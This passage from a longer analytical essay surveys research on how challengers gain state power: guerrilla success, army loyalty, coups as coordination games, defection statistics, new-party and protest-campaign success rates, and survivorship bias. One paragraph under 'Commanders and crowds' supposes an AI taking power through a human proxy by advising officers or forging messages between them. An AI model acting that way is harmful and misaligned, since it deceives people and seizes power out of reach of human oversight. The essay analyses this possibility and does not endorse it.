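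Seven of the nine unsuccessful movements had substantial peasant support, so Guevara's failure to recruit was not typical. Wickham-Crowley found that guerrillas won only where they had strong peasant support, became militarily strong and faced what he calls a "mafiacracy", a regime in which one man runs the state and its army as his own property. Such a ruler has few committed supporters, so moderates and businesspeople can join the guerrillas against him. The United States then tended to withdraw its backing. Elected governments and military juntas had broader support and held out even where many peasants backed the rebels.

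It is hard to be sure which of these conditions were necessary, because there were only two victories and Cuba and Nicaragua had other things in common. Nicaragua is especially informative because guerrillas failed there between 1958 and 1963 against the same family dictatorship. The regime had always been of the vulnerable kind, but it fell only after the rebels had built a much stronger movement and found allies. Personal dictatorships in Haiti and Paraguay likewise survived while they faced no strong guerrilla movement.

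Voluntarists were therefore partly right. Organisers can build a following, an army and an alliance, and some dictators would have stayed in power if nobody had. But a guerrilla band could not turn an elected government into an isolated dictatorship. Starting bands in many countries did not solve this, because the bands all relied on the same mistaken assumption.

Attempts to repeat the Cuban revolution also faced harder conditions than the original. The United States was willing to abandon Batista in 1958, but after Castro's victory it trained armies to prevent another one. An identical guerrilla band might have done better if Cuba had never happened. Anyone who copies a famous success faces this problem, because their opponents know about it too.

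After Guevara's death, many radicals continued the armed struggle in the cities, especially in Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil. Gillespie, in *A Critique of the Urban Guerrilla*, considers the lessons they had drawn from Cuba questionable from the start. The rural movements that grew strong in the 1970s relied more on long, patient organising than on the Cuban example, and even most of those eventually faded.

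The revolutionaries' opponents made a similar mistake. In *Revolution and Reaction*, Weyland argues that conservatives and many centrists also concluded from Cuba that a determined minority could easily seize power. Their fear led them to support military coups across South America, including those in Brazil in 1964 and in Chile and Uruguay in 1973. Weyland thinks another communist takeover was quite unlikely, though this is easier to see in hindsight, and repression was one reason the guerrillas lost. But by his account, the campaigns against the first wave of guerrillas had not destroyed democracy, so stopping a foco evidently did not require a dictatorship.

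## The stance of the security forces

Batista's soldiers were often reluctant to fight for him, while most of the armies that faced Castro's imitators were willing. Many scholars of revolution think the army's willingness to fight usually decides whether a revolution succeeds. In their view, an uprising fails as long as the army stays loyal to the government and can act.

Katharine Chorley's *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943) examines many past revolutions. She argued that the political position of the armed forces generally decides whether a revolution succeeds, according to *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), a review in The Spectator. The reviewer praised the book as pioneering but noted that she had apparently relied on other historians' accounts.

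Russell (1974), in *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force*, tested the idea on a sample that deliberately included failures. She took seven mass rebellions that succeeded (Afghanistan in 1929, Albania in 1924, Bolivia in 1952, Brazil in 1930, China in 1949, Cuba in 1959 and Mexico in 1911) and seven that failed (Austria in 1934, Burma in 1953, Colombia in 1948, Cuba in 1912, Honduras in 1933, Italy in 1914 and Spain in 1934). She scored how large each rebellion was and how disloyal the armed forces were.

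She concluded that the critical difference between the two groups was the armed forces' willingness to fight for the government. She rated South Africa's government as more repressive than Cuba's, but argued that South Africa had seen no similar rebellion because its all-white army would fight for apartheid. Fitch, in *More on the Military in Politics*, found the evidence rather slim because it came mostly from secondary sources and depended on complicated formulas for measuring disloyalty. Her sample can still show whether armies behaved differently when rebels won, but not how often rebellions succeed.

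The political scientist Zoltan Barany states the claim more cautiously in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* (2013), arguing that a revolution needs the army's support or at least its neutrality. A rising that has either can still fail for other reasons.

### How armies choose

In February 2011 President Obama criticised US intelligence agencies for not foreseeing how quickly Tunisia's security forces would abandon its dictator, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. Barany said in KGOU's *‘Military Sociologist’ Zoltan Barany Predicts How Armies Respond To Revolutions* (2016) that he thought the agencies could have predicted it if they had asked the right questions. In response, he wrote *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why*, which sets out those questions and applies them to uprisings in Iran, China, Eastern Europe, Burma and the Arab world.

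The questions cover the army itself, the state, society and foreign countries, roughly in that order of importance. Barany puts most weight on whether the army is united. Religious or ethnic divisions and resentment of a better-paid presidential guard can split it. The government's treatment of its soldiers and the generals' opinion of the government come next. Good pay is not always enough to keep an army loyal. Egypt's army ran a substantial part of the economy in 2011 but disliked President Mubarak's plan to hand power to his son. Armies also often turn on governments that have just lost a war.

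Soldiers are less willing to shoot at a crowd of all ages and political views than at radical young men. An army that has killed many civilians may also be more willing to defend the government, because it may expect to be punished if the government falls.

Barany's most testable claim is that conscripts are much less likely than volunteers to fire on protesters. He lists seven uprisings between 2000 and 2011 against governments with conscript armies, including those in Serbia, Georgia, Tunisia and Egypt, and all seven succeeded. Four uprisings against professional armies, in Burma, Zimbabwe, Iran and Bahrain, all failed. But the pattern is less clear than these cases suggest, because Iran also conscripts soldiers, and so did Syria, whose army violently suppressed peaceful protests in Daraa in March 2011.

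An army can also be loyal but unable to act. The Shah of Iran personally oversaw every promotion above the rank of major in an army of 400,000, and in 1978–79 his generals were not used to making important decisions.

Barany admits that no model can replace detailed knowledge of the country, and he explains his own examples in hindsight. He also says that revolutions against democracies are very rare. His evidence therefore applies better to Batista's Cuba than to the German republic or Finland.

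### The two officers' problem

Barany's factors help explain what soldiers want, but an officer who wants the government to fall may still defend it if he expects his colleagues to. Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, *Seizing Power*, centres on this problem. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do.

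Suppose a general has started a coup, and two officers with equal forces must each decide whether to join him. The coup succeeds if both join and fails if both stay loyal. If they split, their units fight each other, and the officer who joined is worse off because he may also be shot for treason. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the first officer.

| | Second officer joins | Second officer stays loyal |
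|---|---|---|
| First officer joins | 2 | −10 |
| First officer stays loyal | −6 | 2 |

The first officer has no political preference, since he gets 2 whenever he and his colleague make the same choice. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that his colleague will join, joining is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4. Staying loyal is worth 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 2 = −2, so he stays loyal. He does better by joining only if he puts the chance above 60%.

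If the general wins him over politically, so that a successful coup is worth 4 to him instead of 2, the threshold falls only to about 55%, and he still stays loyal if he thinks his colleague is 50% likely to join. An officer who would gain nothing from the coup (0 instead of 2) still joins if he is 70% sure his colleague will. With these numbers, changing officers' expectations of each other has more effect than changing their political preferences. Preferences would matter more if officers cared more about politics or had less to fear from fighting each other.

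The second officer is making the same calculation about the first. Reassuring each man privately therefore isn't enough, because each would still wonder what the other had heard. A public announcement solves this, since everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. This is why plotters try to seize the main radio station and broadcast that nearly the whole army is behind them and that any resistance is minor.

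The announcement need not be true. A review in Australian Outlook of Singh's book describes how successful plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined, which Singh calls "making a fact". The review also notes that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. Generals command more troops than sergeants, and they are also more believable when they claim to have the army's support.

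Good Authority's reviewer once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed most citizens rejected military rule. After reading Singh, the reviewer called this reasoning "totally wrong". Officers do not need the public's approval if they agree among themselves.

### How often coups succeed

*Coups and regimes*, which analyses a data set by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, lists 491 coup attempts in its country-by-country table, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. Powell and Thyne start in 1950 and include only attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. In *Seizing Power*, Singh counts 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 alone, so he must define an attempt more broadly. About half of those attempts also failed.

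A 50% success rate is far higher than the movements in earlier sections could have expected. Coups do better partly because they start inside the armed forces. Their leaders already command armed troops, know the other officers, and can often get close to the head of government. A preacher or party founder has to acquire all of this first.

The other reason is that plotters choose when to act. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models a group that waits until its chances justify the risk of hanging. If its members consider hanging as bad as ruling is good, they act once their chance of success reaches 50%. If they consider it three times as bad, they wait for 75%. The observed success rate then mostly measures how much risk plotters will accept, and is a poor measure of how strong governments are. It would also leave out the plots that officers dropped because their chances never got that high.

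In Capozza's model, a plotter's influence over the result comes from weapons, command and closeness to the ruler, and extra supporters add nothing. So the success rate of coups is a poor guide to an outsider's chances, however many followers he has.

### Defection and mass campaigns

Soldiers, police or officials defect when they refuse to obey the government or join its opponents. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, measured how strongly defection by the security forces correlated with success in 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They counted only large-scale failures to carry out orders, not routine desertions.

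| Campaigns compared | Ratio for success against failure, with and without defections |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 46.51 |
| Violent | 2.10 (not statistically significant) |
| Both kinds, where the government used violence | 4.44 |

The article describes the first figure as a forty-six-fold increase in the likelihood of success, but this overstates the effect, because 46.51 is an odds ratio. Suppose that without defections one nonviolent campaign succeeded for every ten that failed, a success rate of 9%. Multiplying those odds by 46.51 gives a success rate of about 82%, roughly nine times as high. The estimate is also probably imprecise, because it is based on only 94 campaigns.

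The weak result for violent campaigns is a problem for Chorley and Russell, whose theory should apply most to armed risings. Only about 32% of the successful violent campaigns involved major defections, compared with 52% of the successful nonviolent ones. The sample may explain some of this, because it includes wars against foreign occupiers, whose armies can stay loyal and still withdraw. Armed groups were also nearly three times as likely to succeed, by the same kind of ratio, when a foreign state openly supported them. An army that stays in its barracks may not count as having defected, although Barany would say that its neutrality helped the rebels.

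Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent methods to produce more defections, but found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, still describe the evidence on this as "limited and mixed". They think this is partly because researchers have lumped together different kinds of disloyalty.

A review of the later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, in E-International Relations reports a less dramatic figure, with defections raising a campaign's probability of success by 60%. Chenoweth and Stephan have since issued corrected tables for the book, in April 2026. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, also found that the book had misreported some results and that others changed under modest changes to the statistical model. They mainly dispute the claim that nonviolence works better than violence,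 so the link between defection and success may hold up even if they are right, though its exact size is uncertain.

### The earlier cases compared

The table applies the claim to bids for power from earlier sections. The third column shows whether the challenger had an ally who could give orders to the army or police.

| Bid | What soldiers and police did | Ally in command | Result | Fits the claim? |
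|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, January 1919 | Most of the garrison stayed in barracks; other troops and Freikorps fought | None | Failed | Partly: the garrison's neutrality was not enough |
| Hungary, 1919 | The old army had largely dissolved | None needed | Took power, then lost to a foreign army | Yes |
| Munich, spring 1919 | Some local soldiers joined; troops from outside attacked | None | Failed | Yes |
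| Kapp, 1920 | The army would not fight the rebels | Lüttwitz, himself a commander | Failed | No: the army stood aside and he still lost |
| March Action, 1921 | Police and troops fought | None | Failed | Yes |
| Mussolini, 1922 | Received no order for martial law | The king | Took power | Not tested |
| Hitler, 1923 | State police fired; the army followed Lossow | None: Ludendorff had prestige but no command | Failed | Yes |
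| Lapua, 1932 | The army stayed loyal; most of the Civil Guard stayed at home | None | Failed | Yes |
| Hitler, 1933 | Obeyed the new chancellor | President Hindenburg | Took power | Not tested |
| Degrelle, 1937 | Had no part in it | None | Failed | No: voters stopped him |
| Iron Guard, 1941 | The army crushed the revolt | Antonescu, until he turned against it | Failed | Yes |
| Castro, 1956–59 | Many were reluctant to fight; some units surrendered | A senior general negotiated near the end | Took power | Yes |
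| Guevara, 1967 | The army fought | None | Failed | Yes |

No challenger in the table won against an army that was willing and able to fight him. That is consistent with the claim but does not prove it, because the cases were hand-picked.

Kapp's defeat contradicts the idea that the army's stance settles the outcome. The army let him into Berlin, but strikers and officials defeated him. This is strictly consistent with Barany's weaker version, in which the army's neutrality is necessary but may not be enough. Under Powell and Thyne's rule, his putsch would count as a failed coup because he held the capital for less than a week. The army's stance also doesn't explain the defeats of Degrelle, Coughlin and Poujade, who lost long before the army would have had to take a side.

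Mussolini and Hitler were appointed to office while their armies went on obeying orders, so neither needed soldiers to defect. A movement with an ally at the top of the state can therefore take power without defections, but only as long as he remains an ally, and Antonescu turned against the Iron Guard.

### Cause or consequence

Soldiers sometimes abandon a government because it is already losing, so defection would be correlated with success even if it did not cause it. China is in Russell's successful group, but its Nationalist army fought the communists for years, and many units changed sides only once the war was going badly for it. Some of the surrenders in Cuba also followed defeats in the mountains.

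Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their figures cannot separate the two explanations. They recorded each campaign by its peak year and counted defections up to its end. A further objection to Russell's scores is that anyone judging an army's loyalty decades later already knows who won.

One way around this is to look at features an army had before the uprising. Barany's comparison of conscripts and volunteers does this, since protesters cannot change how the government recruited its soldiers years earlier. But governments do not choose how to recruit at random. A ruler who distrusts his people may prefer volunteers and also be more willing to use them against a crowd.

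Another method is to reconstruct a single attempt hour by hour and see who changed sides when. Singh did this for seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, drawing on about 300 hours of interviews with participants. The order of events is also fairly clear in the two German putsches. Before the Ehrhardt Brigade entered Berlin in March 1920, nearly all the senior officers had refused to defend the government. In 1923 Lossow and Seisser disowned Hitler in the middle of the night, about nine hours before the police fired on his march. In both cases the commanders' decisions came before the result and probably helped to cause it.

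Singh's theory suggests that the circularity is also partly real. Officers join a coup because they expect it to win, and it wins because they join. The strong link between defection and success may therefore overstate how much a challenger would gain by winning over one more unit, unless that unit's decision changed everyone else's expectations.

### Commanders and crowds

Speeches that draw a crowd are of limited use on a colonel, who wants to know what the other colonels will do and may report anyone who asks for his support. In the 1923 Beer Hall Putsch, Hitler's oratory did not win over Lossow and Seisser, who disowned him once they were free to leave. A bluff about who has joined also fails once somebody can check it by telephone.

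On the other hand, there are few commanders to convince. Persuading them might be easier for an AI working through a human proxy than building a mass party, particularly if the AI could advise several officers at once or forge messages between them. It would first need to reach the officers and gain their trust, and officers who knew that messages were easy to forge might insist on meeting in person.

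A mass following can still influence the army indirectly. In Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Erica Chenoweth lists large, diverse participation and loyalty shifts among the security forces as separate requirements for a successful campaign. Levine reports, in notes on the 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, that 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns achieved defections. A big crowd may convince soldiers that the government is finished, and some soldiers may have relatives in the crowd. But campaigns also grow when a government looks weak, so their size may not have caused all of those defections.

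Codreanu's movement had enrolled a larger share of the population than the Nazis had, but its size did not help him. Size did not help the protesters in Bahrain in 2011 either. Most were Shia Muslims, while the army was Sunni and included mercenaries, and Barany thinks the protesters had no chance of winning it over. Soldiers who expect revenge if the government falls are also hard to persuade, although a believable promise of amnesty might help. Chile's junta made immunity one of its main conditions for giving up power in 1990.

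Barany finds that ordinary soldiers, sergeants and junior officers are usually the most receptive to rebels, because they are often badly paid and have less to lose than generals. But coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them. Someone who relies on public persuasion will therefore mostly reach the soldiers who can do least on their own. They must win over so many of these soldiers that officers can no longer count on being obeyed. The Bolsheviks did this in 1917, but it took them months, and the army was losing a war.

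## How often bids for power succeed

Most movements fail long before soldiers have to take a side. Nobody seems to have counted how many persuasion-led bids for power succeed, but researchers have counted successes and failures among new political parties, American protest groups and mass campaigns against governments. The success rates they found range from 3% to 51%, mainly because they started counting at different points and defined success differently.

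### New parties in the Netherlands

Elections leave unusually good records, because officials list every party on the ballot, however badly it does. Krouwel and Lucardie (2008), in *Waiting in the wings*, counted 63 newcomers in Dutch politics since 1989. Ten won at least one seat in parliament, and two joined a government. Three of the ten disappeared after a single term.

16% of the newcomers reached the third stage, gaining seats, and 3% reached the fourth, sharing in government. With so few cases, luck could have changed both figures a lot. The 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly what underlying rates would fit the counts, are 9% to 27% for winning a seat and 1% to 11% for joining a government. These intervals are only a rough guide because they assume the 63 parties were independent. They were not fully independent, since parties in the same election face the same public mood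 and compete for the same voters.

The success rate depends heavily on whether counting starts at a party's first candidacy or its first seat. Two of the ten parties with seats joined a government, which is 20%. That is six times the rate for the same set of parties when counting starts at the first candidacy.

Neither party controlled the state, because Dutch governments are coalitions. When none of *n* attempts succeeds, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit for the true success rate at 3/*n*, which is about 5% here.

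These figures are probably higher than they would be in most countries. The Netherlands votes as a single district for 150 seats, so a party needs only about 0.67% of the vote to win one. *Imitating the newcomer* (Otjes, 2012) reports that 125 parties ran between 1918 and 1940, and that 173 tried to enter parliament after 1946.

Otjes studied 19 genuinely new parties that won seats after 1946, about 11% of the 173 parties. This is only a rough success rate, because the 173 include mergers of established parties, such as the Christian Democrats, but it is reasonably close to the 16% that Krouwel and Lucardie found over a shorter period. In Britain, where a candidate has to come first in a district to win a seat, Mosley's fascists never won one.

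Some newcomers have also got further since 2008. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, founded in 2006, came first in the 2023 election. In 2024 it joined a government with three other parties, two of them less than six years old. Wilders did not become prime minister, and his party quit the government within a year. His party was probably one of the original 63, and if so, at least three of them have now shared in government.

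### New parties elsewhere

Many new parties die even after some success. *Perspectives on Political Party Death*, by Bolleyer, Ibenskas and Bischoff, followed 144 new parties in 17 established democracies between 1968 and 2011, all of which had won a seat in the national parliament or 2% of the national vote at least once. By 2011, 64 of them (44%) had died, meaning they had permanently stopped running candidates, even for local office. These 64 parties had lasted 13 years on average.

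Parties that grew out of an existing organisation, such as a religious or environmental group, were more likely to survive. At about 13 years old, they had a 54% lower risk of dying than parties without such roots. This is discouraging for a founder who has an audience but no organisation. However, 17 parties lasted more than five years without ever winning a seat, so a group can survive for years without any prospect of power.

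The 56% of parties that survived had already done better than most new parties. In the Netherlands, about five in six newcomers never won a seat, and nearly all of those would also have fallen short of 2% of the vote. A newly founded party's chance of lasting is presumably much lower than 56%.

Larger studies are more useful for explaining when new parties succeed than for estimating how often they do. Chiru, Popescu and Székely (2020), in *Political opportunity structures and the parliamentary entry*, analysed 351 elections in 35 democracies and recorded whether at least one new party won seats. An election in which one new party got in and twenty failed is therefore recorded the same way as one in which the only new party got in. They found that new parties were more likely to get in where each district elected many members. Unstable governments also helped parties that were genuinely new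 or had split from older ones. Genuinely new parties did worse the more elections a democracy had already held.

*Survival of the fittest* (Van de Wardt, Berkhout and Vermeulen, 2020) covers 509 parties in 21 democracies, but defines "entry" as only running for the first time. Mainstream parties were more likely to give up when there were more parties than the country's voters and electoral rules could sustain. Crowding had no consistent effect on niche parties, which in this study include communists, greens and the radical right. Extreme parties may therefore be able to survive in a crowded field, but survival is only the second stage of a bid for power.

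### Protest groups in the United States

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) examines a sample of 53 American groups that challenged people in authority between 1800 and 1945. Gamson asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of its supporters, and whether those supporters gained the benefits it had sought. By either measure, about half of the groups succeeded.

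However, most of the groups wanted something from their opponents, such as recognition for a union. A smaller number wanted to displace their opponents altogether, and these very rarely succeeded. Only these groups resemble bids for power, so applying the overall success rate to a revolutionary party would be a serious mistake. Gamson's two measures, acceptance and benefits, also fit the five stages poorly, since a group could win both without holding any office.

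Gamson thought that organisation and tactics helped explain which groups won. In *The Weakness of Organization* (1980), the sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data and found that organisation and tactics seemed to make little difference once he separated the groups that wanted to displace their opponents from the rest. Groups were more likely to succeed during national crises, whatever their methods. Gamson did not accept this, and 53 cases may be too few to settle the question. But if Goldstone was right, a very skilled organiser would gain less from that skill than one might expect, at least until a crisis came.

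### Campaigns against governments

Mass campaigns have a much better record. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan used 323 of them in their work on defection. To enter their dataset, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), a campaign had to involve at least 1,000 people and aim to overthrow a regime, not merely reform it. It counted as a success only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. India's independence movement therefore counts as a partial success, because the British took longer than a year to leave.

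*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Among the 565 that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded outright. Another 16% of the nonviolent and 12% of the violent campaigns had limited success.

These rates are a poor guide to the chances of a founder who starts with no followers. By the time 1,000 people are taking part, the organisers have already won support, and many campaigns grow far larger. In the 1990s the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of its country's population. Even Codreanu's Legion had enrolled only about 1.5% of Romanians, although joining a movement takes more commitment than going to a protest.

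A campaign can also succeed without giving its organisers any power. Protests and strikes helped to overthrow Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia in 1974, but a military dictatorship replaced him. Chenoweth also counts independence from a colonial power as success. The share of campaigns whose own leaders ended up controlling a state must therefore be lower than 51%, possibly much lower.

Campaigns have also become less successful. From the 1960s to about 2010, more than 40% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and in the 1990s 65% did. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022), which covers 389 movements between 1945 and 2013, dates the start of the nonviolent decline to 2001. The newest rates end in 2019, because a version of the dataset that runs to 2021 does not yet have a release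 date, according to Chenoweth's *Data Projects*.

The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a page about the research group that Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010, a much bleaker figure. The page does not explain how this figure was calculated. It probably covers a narrower group of movements, and it may also require more than the fall of a ruler to count a movement as successful.

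In allAfrica's *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (2026), the political scientists Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl describe a study of whether mass campaigns in autocracies led to regime change or democracy between 1900 and 2019. Before 1980, mass campaigns made rulers more likely to fall, but democracy did not usually follow. From the early 1980s until about 2011, campaigns were strongly associated with both regime change and democracy. After that, Rudolfsen and Dahl found no detectable link with either. The decline would be substantially smaller only if around ten of the unsuccessful campaigns after 2010 had brought democracy.

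Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline. In 2020, Chenoweth mostly blamed the movements themselves, which had become smaller and relied too heavily on street demonstrations. By 2025, Chenoweth gave more weight to the falling number of defections, especially by security forces. Rudolfsen and Dahl found that the timing of the decline did not match changes in the size, diversity and leadership of campaigns, or changes in repression. They admit that their measures are crude and that they do not know the cause. Even without an agreed explanation, the success rate since 2010 is probably a better starting point for estimating a new campaign's chances than the rate for the whole century.

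Mark Beissinger's *The Revolutionary City* (2022) covers 345 revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014, including only those with at least 1,000 participants. Its main finding is that revolutions have moved from the countryside to the cities, where large crowds can bring down a government quickly but often change less afterwards. This is another reason not to treat a government's fall as proof that the protest organisers now control the state.

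### Failures that nobody recorded

Historians record campaigns that overthrow a government, whatever their methods, and usually record failed civil wars too. But a peaceful campaign that attracts 2,000 people and then dwindles may leave few traces, particularly in a country with little foreign press. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) compares researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

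Suppose researchers find every success but miss some of the failures. The true success rate is then:

true rate = recorded rate ÷ (1 + missing failures per recorded case)

If the list omits one failed campaign for every campaign it includes, a recorded success rate of 51% falls to about 26%. If it omits nine, the rate falls to 5%.

Nobody knows how many campaigns are missing from Chenoweth's original dataset, but there is some evidence from South America. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 campaigns there that the dataset had left out. Eleven of them were nonviolent, and only three of those eleven (27%) had succeeded, about half the success rate of the nonviolent campaigns in the dataset. Chenoweth accepted that the first version had missed some cases but replied that Lehoucq may have used different rules for which cases to include.

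Dworschak tested how much missing failures could matter for the claim that nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones. He took a statistical model of 134 campaigns and added one failed nonviolent campaign, drawn from 28 that the model had excluded because some of their data were missing. He estimated the missing values and repeated the exercise 10,000 times. Adding one failure usually made the advantage of nonviolence statistically insignificant.

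One extra failure would hardly change the success rate, so this result mainly weakens the comparison between the two methods. Crabtree and Holbein also dispute the comparison, and Chenoweth and Stephan defended it in a paper in August 2026. The greater risk to the success rate is that many small campaigns were never recorded.

Rebel groups disappear from the record in a similar way. The political scientist Janet Lewis traced the rebel groups formed in Uganda since the 1980s for *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), and found that most collapsed while they were still small. Many lists of civil wars leave such groups out because they include only conflicts that have killed a minimum number of people. A rebel leader whose dozen followers go home after a month is therefore not counted as a failure. Wickham-Crowley's comparison of eleven guerrilla movements also leaves out groups that collapsed early.

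Even the Dutch election records are incomplete. A party has to collect signatures and pay a deposit before it can appear on the ballot, so the records leave out people who tried to found a party and gave up before that point. They are still much closer to a full count than any list of campaigns.

Better recording might explain part of the decline since 2010. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn about events that would once have gone unreported, and many of those events are presumably failures. If researchers now find more failures, the recorded success rate would fall even if campaigns succeeded as often as before. But better recording is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the success rate of violent campaigns has fallen too, and researchers were always fairly likely to hear about those.

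### Counting attempts or movements

Hitler failed to seize power in 1923 and became chancellor in 1933. The Nazi Party's success rate is 50% if each attempt is counted separately, and 100% if the movement is counted once, as a success.

The German Communist Party tried to take power in January 1919, March 1921 and October 1923, and failed each time. The combined success rate for the Nazis and the communists is one in five if we count attempts, and one in two if we count movements. Counting by movement gives a higher rate whenever a group fails several times before it wins.

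Both ways of counting are valid. The rate per attempt is the relevant one when a group is about to storm the ministries. Estimating whether a newly founded party will ever govern requires the rate per movement, measured over a long enough period to see the outcome, since a count that stopped in 1928 would have included the Nazis among the failed movements.

It is also hard to say what counts as one attempt. The Nazis fought national elections in 1928 and 1930 and two more in 1932. If each of those was a bid for power, the party failed five times before Hitler's appointment, counting the 1923 putsch, and its success rate per attempt falls from 50% to 17%. Researchers should therefore define an attempt before looking at the results, because otherwise they can easily choose the definition that gives the answer they prefer.

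Krouwel and Lucardie counted parties, so a party that won no seats at one election and won one at the next would count as a single success. Chenoweth and Stephan come closer to counting attempts, because under their one-year rule, a campaign that fails does not count as a success if the same movement wins a decade later. In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, Race Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) object to judging movements by whether a leader falls in a single round of protest, because they argue this hides real gains. Both work for organisations that promote nonviolent action, so they have some reason to prefer a more generous measure. But failed attempts can bring gains, as when the trial after the Beer Hall Putsch made Hitler known throughout Germany.

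Failure can also make the next attempt harder. Because of the March Action, for example, the German communists lost many of the trade union organisers they would have needed in 1923. A movement's second attempt may therefore have a better or worse chance than its first, and a single success rate per attempt hides the difference.

### A range for each stage

Nobody has counted how often people who start with few resources gain control of a state. The ranges in the table come from different groups of attempts, so the second column matters as much as the third.

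| Stage reached | Among which attempts | Defensible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Winning followers | Everyone who tries | Unknown | Nobody records the people who attract no followers |
| 2. Surviving as an organisation | New parties of any size | Below 56% | 80 of 144 parties that had already won a seat or 2% of the vote still existed in 2011 (Bolleyer and colleagues) |
| 3. Gaining seats or territory | New parties in an open system | 9–27% | 10 of 63 Dutch newcomers (Krouwel and Lucardie) |
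| 4. Sharing in government | New parties in an open system | 1–11% | 2 of the same 63 |
| 5. Controlling the state | Groups that start with few resources | Below 5% | None of the same 63; perhaps one in twenty or fewer interwar fascist movements |
| 5. Controlling the state | Mass campaigns already under way | Below 34% if nonviolent, below 8% if violent | Campaigns since 2010 that removed a government or won independence (Chenoweth) |

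The 5% limit for groups that start with few resources is the least certain figure in the table, and the true rate could easily be a tenth of that or less. Dutch parties are a weak test of the limit, because hardly any of them can have hoped to govern alone. The fascist movements did want complete control, but historians know about them because they left some mark, and two successes are too few for a precise estimate. In both cases, counting the missing failures would lower the rate further. A group's chances would be well above average in a country whose government is collapsing, as Hungary's was in 1919.

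Averaging the rows would not give anyone's actual chance of success, because the rows cover attempts at different stages. A movement with a million people in the streets has already got past the point where most attempts end. A shopkeeper with a pamphlet is still at the start, so the shopkeeper's chance of ever controlling the state includes the chance of building such a movement, and there are hardly any records of how often that happens.

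## What lists of winners can and cannot show

Hitler and Lenin are good evidence that a founder with few resources can end up ruling a country. Learning why such bids for power succeed, or how often, also requires knowing about the people who failed.

### Explaining success

Political scientists used to select on the dependent variable almost routinely, choosing cases by their outcome. Barbara Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) explains the problem. If countries A and B grew quickly and share some feature, researchers still need to check the countries that grew slowly, because countries C to G may have the same feature.

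Geddes's simplest example concerns trade unions. Many scholars had concluded that tight control of organised labour helped growth, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all kept such control while their economies boomed. Geddes scored labour repression across the developing world and found it just as common in slow-growing countries. The same mistake is easy to make about fascism. The movements that failed also had militias and leader cults, so the presence of these features in Mussolini's and Hitler's movements does not show that they caused the two men's success.

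Geddes also tested part of *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Theda Skocpol's explanation of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Skocpol argued that a foreign military threat pushes the state into reforms, landowners resist, the elite splits, and peasants in self-governing villages take the opportunity to rebel. Skocpol looked at some countries that had no revolution, but not to check the link between foreign threats and revolutions. Geddes found nine Latin American countries with the kind of landowners and villages the theory requires. She counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and had also been invaded or lost territory, and allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow.

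| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Serious defeat in the previous 20 years | 1 (Bolivia, 1952) | 7 |
| No such defeat | 2 (Mexico, 1910; Nicaragua, 1979) | All other periods |

Defeat usually did not lead to revolution, and two of the three revolutions happened without a defeat. Geddes did not think this settled the question, because Mexico and Nicaragua might count as threatened under a looser definition of threat.

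Defeat may still have made revolution more likely. In *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), Sekhon notes that one defeat in eight led to a revolution. For comparison, he took four of the countries and divided their years with neither a defeat nor a revolution into twenty-year blocks. There were about 34 of these blocks and two revolutions without a defeat, a rate of one revolution in eighteen. On these figures, defeat more than doubled the chance of revolution. Only one revolution followed a defeat, so the difference could easily be luck, but a cause can matter a great deal and still fail to produce its effect most of the time. Sekhon agrees with Geddes that Skocpol's own cases could not have shown whether defeat made revolution more likely.

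Collier and Mahoney (1996) object in *Insights and Pitfalls* that Geddes tested the theory on the wrong countries, since Skocpol had limited it to wealthy agrarian states without a colonial past and explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia. This is a fair defence of Skocpol's theory, but it does not justify her choice of cases, because three revolutions cannot show how often foreign threats lead to revolution in any kind of state.

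### When the failures disappear

Choosing cases at random does not prevent survivorship bias if the failures have already disappeared. Geddes imagines a military innovation in the sixteenth century that states had to adopt or be conquered. Every state that survived into the eighteenth century would have adopted it, so a random sample of those states could not show that it had mattered.

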